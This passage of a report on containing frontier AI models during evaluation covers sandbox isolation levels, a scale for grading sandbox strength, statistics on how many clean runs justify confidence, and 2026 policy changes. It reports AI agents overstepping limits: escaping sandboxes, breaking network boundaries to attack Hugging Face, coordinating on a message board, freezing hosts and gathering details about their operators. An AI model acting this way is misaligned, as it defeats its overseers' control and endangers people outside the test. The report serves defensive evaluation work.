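There is less agreement about gVisor. NVIDIA's examples don't include it, but Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on claude.ai. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its evaluation system Hawk, describes a strict setting that uses either gVisor or a microVM on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, depending on the installation. No one has published a test of a model against gVisor, so evaluators have to choose between gVisor and a microVM based on their designs.

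### Grading sandboxes on a scale

The *agent sandbox taxonomy*, a community project, scores sandbox products on seven layers of defence, including compute isolation, the network and credentials. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains how the taxonomy grades the strength of each layer.

| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
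| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The program in the sandbox can ignore or bypass the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit, and only an operator can change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit and cannot undo it once applied |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as with a microVM or a missing network device |

The scale helps find overlooked layers but is less useful for judging whether a layer will withstand an attack, because it rates the type of mechanism, not how well it was built or tested. A kernel exploit can defeat a restriction that scores 3. A microVM scores 4 for compute isolation, yet a flaw in Kata let a root user in the guest gain root on the host. Most of the project's product scores are also based on documentation, not hands-on tests.

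Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. TechRadar estimates from public information that, at the time of the July attack, OpenAI scored 2 for its network boundary and 0 or 1 for credential protection. By that estimate, OpenAI would have failed the check because of its credential protection, but agents also broke through the network boundary, which met the threshold. Evaluators of models with strong cyber skills should therefore ask for a network score above 2.

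TechRadar also points out that the taxonomy doesn't cover responses to a containment failure, such as shutting the agent down, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. Both affect how much damage an escaped agent can do. RAND's better-known scale of five security levels concerns the theft of model weights and doesn't grade sandboxes.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model has the same probability p of escaping in every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without an escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with n clean runs is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

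p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The result is a little lower than the Wilson limits given earlier because it allows for error in only one direction. The table applies the formula to another 1,000 planned runs.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the escape rate | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 more runs at that rate |
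|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

Three thousand test runs without an escape can't rule out an escape rate high enough to make an escape in the next 1,000 runs more likely than not. To rule out a chance above 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 clean test runs for every planned run.

No published test of a strong boundary comes close to these numbers. If each run lasted 12 hours, as Trail of Bits' work on QEMU did, 3,000 runs would take one machine about four years.

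The true escape rate may be far below the upper limit, and it probably is if the test tells the model to escape and the planned evaluation does not. Clean runs alone can't prove this, so an evaluator who wants to show that the rate is very low also needs evidence from the sandbox's design, such as the absence of any route from the machine to the internet.

### Why runs are not independent

Runs in the same sandbox share its flaws, which changes both the risk and the value of testing. Two sandboxes can have the same average escape rate of 0.1% for different reasons. In sandbox A, each run has an independent 0.1% chance of escape. In sandbox B, there is a 0.1% chance that the software contains a flaw the model can exploit every time, and without that flaw the model can never escape.

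In a batch of 1,000 runs, sandbox A has a 63% chance of at least one escape, but if any occur, there will usually be only one or two. Sandbox B has a 0.1% chance of any escape, but if one run escapes, all 1,000 do. With B, a single clean test run would show that no run will escape that version of the software. Another 2,999 clean runs would add no information, and none of these results would apply to a new version with different flaws.

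Real sandboxes fall somewhere between A and B. A flaw may be present in every run while the model finds it in only a few. Statisticians have a standard way to adjust for such overlap. If runs come in groups of m that share a configuration, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

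independent ones. For example, with ten configurations, 300 runs on each and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 97. The upper limit on the escape rate then rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for sandbox escapes, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

Runs also stop being independent when agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board. A sandbox can also become much weaker between batches even if nobody changes it. A virtual machine with no recorded escapes in June 2026 could have been vulnerable to a public exploit method in July, after Januscape became known.

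A record of clean runs therefore applies only to the model, token budget and software version that produced it. Marchand and colleagues warn that larger budgets, repeated attempts or many agents working in parallel can push a system past a capability threshold. Even a security update invalidates the record, because the new version may have new flaws. Installing the update is usually still safer, though.

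### A rule for choosing the boundary

None of this guidance specifies which test result should prompt a move from one isolation boundary to the next. The published results support a rule like the one below, which sets the minimum isolation for each level of ability a model has demonstrated.

| What the model has shown | Minimum isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No escape, even from a badly configured container | A patched container on a machine with nothing valuable | The model may still succeed with a larger budget or a better prompt |
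| Escape through a planted misconfiguration | A virtual machine with a container inside | One mistake in the container's settings could let it out |
| Escape through published software flaws, or working kernel exploits with defences on | A microVM with no network connection and prompt updates | The model can use a flaw before the fix reaches the host |
| An unknown flaw found in a kernel, hypervisor or VMM, or a host frozen or taken over from inside a virtual machine | Separate hardware with no internet connection, and a microVM inside it | The model has shown that it can attack the virtual machine's own boundary |

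Almost no current agents belong in the top row, since even the weakest model in SandboxEscapeBench's first round escaped from some of the containers. gVisor could replace the microVM in the third row, as in Hawk, but there is less evidence for it.

The evaluator should place a model by its best result, not its average, and should not assume that a model that refused or stopped early was unable to do the task. An untested model should start one row below its predecessor, so if the predecessor needed a microVM, the new model starts on separate hardware. Any test that asks a model to attack a hypervisor should run on separate hardware, whatever the model's earlier scores.

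Network access needs a separate decision, because several of the 2026 incidents involved no escape. The best default is no internet connection at any level, with the packages a task needs installed beforehand. If that isn't possible, every service the sandbox can reach becomes part of its boundary. OpenAI's agents got out through a package service, and the company now recommends attacking such services during testing too.

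Evaluators can easily overlook tools that the model's developer runs on its own servers, such as web search. METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools and that enabling one amounts to granting network access.

Evaluators should have more than a series of clean runs before moving back to weaker isolation. Better evidence would be that a model known to be capable of such attacks repeatedly failed to break out of the exact version of the container or virtual machine they plan to use. Few such tests exist, so for now evaluators can mostly use results to justify strengthening isolation rather than weakening it.

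The threshold for moving from a microVM to separate hardware is the least certain part of the rule. It rests mainly on one engineer's test of QEMU and on host freezes that might never have led to escapes. There is a reason to accept the stricter threshold until better tests exist, because too little isolation may harm someone outside the evaluation, while too much wastes time and money.

### A model with a perfect score and one zero-day

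A model that has solved every planted task should next be evaluated in at least a microVM with no network connection. If the model also found a zero-day, whether that isolation is enough depends on where the zero-day was.

If the model found a flaw in a video library such as FFmpeg, it has shown that it can find flaws but not that it can attack the software containing it, so a microVM is a defensible choice. If the flaw was in a kernel, hypervisor or VMM, the rule requires separate hardware, even if the model never produced a working exploit.

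Mythos Preview was in this second position in April 2026, after it found a flaw in a VMM but could not turn it into an escape. Separate hardware is still reasonable for such a model, because it failed with only one flaw in one program, and an attacker can combine several, as GPT-5.6-Cyber later did against QEMU. The model could also find another flaw after the first is fixed.

The number of planned runs also affects how much isolation is needed. At an escape rate of 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one escape is 2% over 20 runs and 63% over 1,000. An evaluator might accept a microVM for a brief test of a harmless skill but require separate hardware for a long series of cyber tests.

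Testers should also remove information that could help the model. AISI asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent had no outside network access except to language models through internal proxies. It identified AISI by name and worked out the operator's full name, part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of AISI's research. Some of this came from names in network settings and security certificates. The agent learned all of this without escaping, and an agent that did escape could use such details to choose its next target.

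### What stronger isolation costs

Stronger isolation makes some evaluations slower and others impossible. METR reports that for Hawk, on a Kata microVM with half a processor, a loop that ran one program after another started about 35 a second under the most restricted setting and about 410 under the open one. The main cause is monitoring rather than virtualization, because the restricted setting makes each program wait until the system has recorded its start. With 64 loops running at once, the difference between the settings disappeared.

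Some tasks need features that the stronger sandboxes lack. None of METR's hardened options can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox. If an evaluator insists on having a graphics processor, Hawk runs that part of the task in an ordinary container that shares the machine's kernel, so an evaluation of machine-learning skills may have much weaker isolation than one of web browsing. Kata microVMs can't run 32-bit programs, and Hawk shuts down a Kata microVM once it has moved about 8 GiB of data in and out. The Nitro microVMs block the sandbox that the Chromium browser uses to protect itself.

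Strict isolation also makes it harder to compare models with humans. Human participants can't log in under Hawk's strict setting, so they have to work under the standard one. If a study compared them with a model under the strict setting, the humans and the model would have different tools and permissions. The evaluator can reduce the difference by putting both on the same hardened sandbox without the other strict rules, but this loosens control over the model.

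Cutting off the internet also makes results less realistic. A model that uses downloaded source code and papers, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did, may perform worse offline than it would for a user who lets it browse. The evaluator can narrow the gap by copying likely reference material into the sandbox, but has to guess what the model would have looked up.

OpenAI has faced these burdens on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter requirements caused significant expense and delay in OpenAI's frontier research. The company's expanded monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

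### What developers and institutes changed in 2026

Before the summer's incidents became public, engineers at AISI had begun using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in AISI's research platform. AISI published an account of the exercise on 7 July. Such an exercise checks an evaluator's own sandbox more directly than a benchmark score does.

METR's Hawk guards against the same danger by not starting a run if it can't provide the isolation the evaluator requested. An evaluator who doesn't request a level of isolation still usually gets an ordinary container, unless the installation's operator has made the strict setting the default.

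OpenAI made the largest changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security, the company stopped work on its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

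The strictest requirements applied to Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with "Critical" capability, meaning one that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach this level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter controls. Some training and evaluations met them by mid-August, but many others were still waiting to move to upgraded environments. OpenAI was right to tighten containment because the model might be dangerous, without waiting for proof.

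OpenAI also aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system detects a concern. In Trail of Bits' first round, the model took about an hour in total to freeze the host. Monitoring at this speed can limit the damage from an escape, but it can't be relied on to prevent one.

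On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They include the advice on attacking sandboxes with checkpoints and recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. OpenAI presented the guidelines as a step towards safety cases, a method developed by industries with serious accident risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

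A safety case suits the sandbox problem because it can combine test results with arguments based on the sandbox's design, which clean runs can't replace. The evaluator would also have to write down assumptions, such as that a package service has no path to the internet, so that someone else could challenge them. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or their release to customers.

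By November, OpenAI had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that training frontier models without live internet access is the responsible approach. The company now places them in sandboxes with restricted privileges, inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out, reach the internet or contact agents they should be kept apart from. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face attack showed why sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. This setup is close to the strictest row of the rule above, although OpenAI describes virtual machines on an isolated cluster rather than a separate physical machine for each test.

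### Advice, law and proposals since October

Most of these changes are voluntary. On 20 August, the NCSC published practical advice for organisations that run AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence develops, according to the news site DIGIT.

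As of early December 2026, no binding rule appears to specify what kind of sandbox an evaluator must use. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act come closest. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers released models and some internal use where a model might get around human oversight, so it could apply to certain tests of unreleased models.

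The most recent proposals would tie safeguards to capability. By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed shared standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set capability limit, but it did not specify who would enforce the limits. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development.

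OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It is therefore a poor basis for choosing a sandbox, because a model that works through a problem for millions of tokens may escape from containers that seem secure judging by its perplexity. Results from escape and exploit tests would be a better basis.
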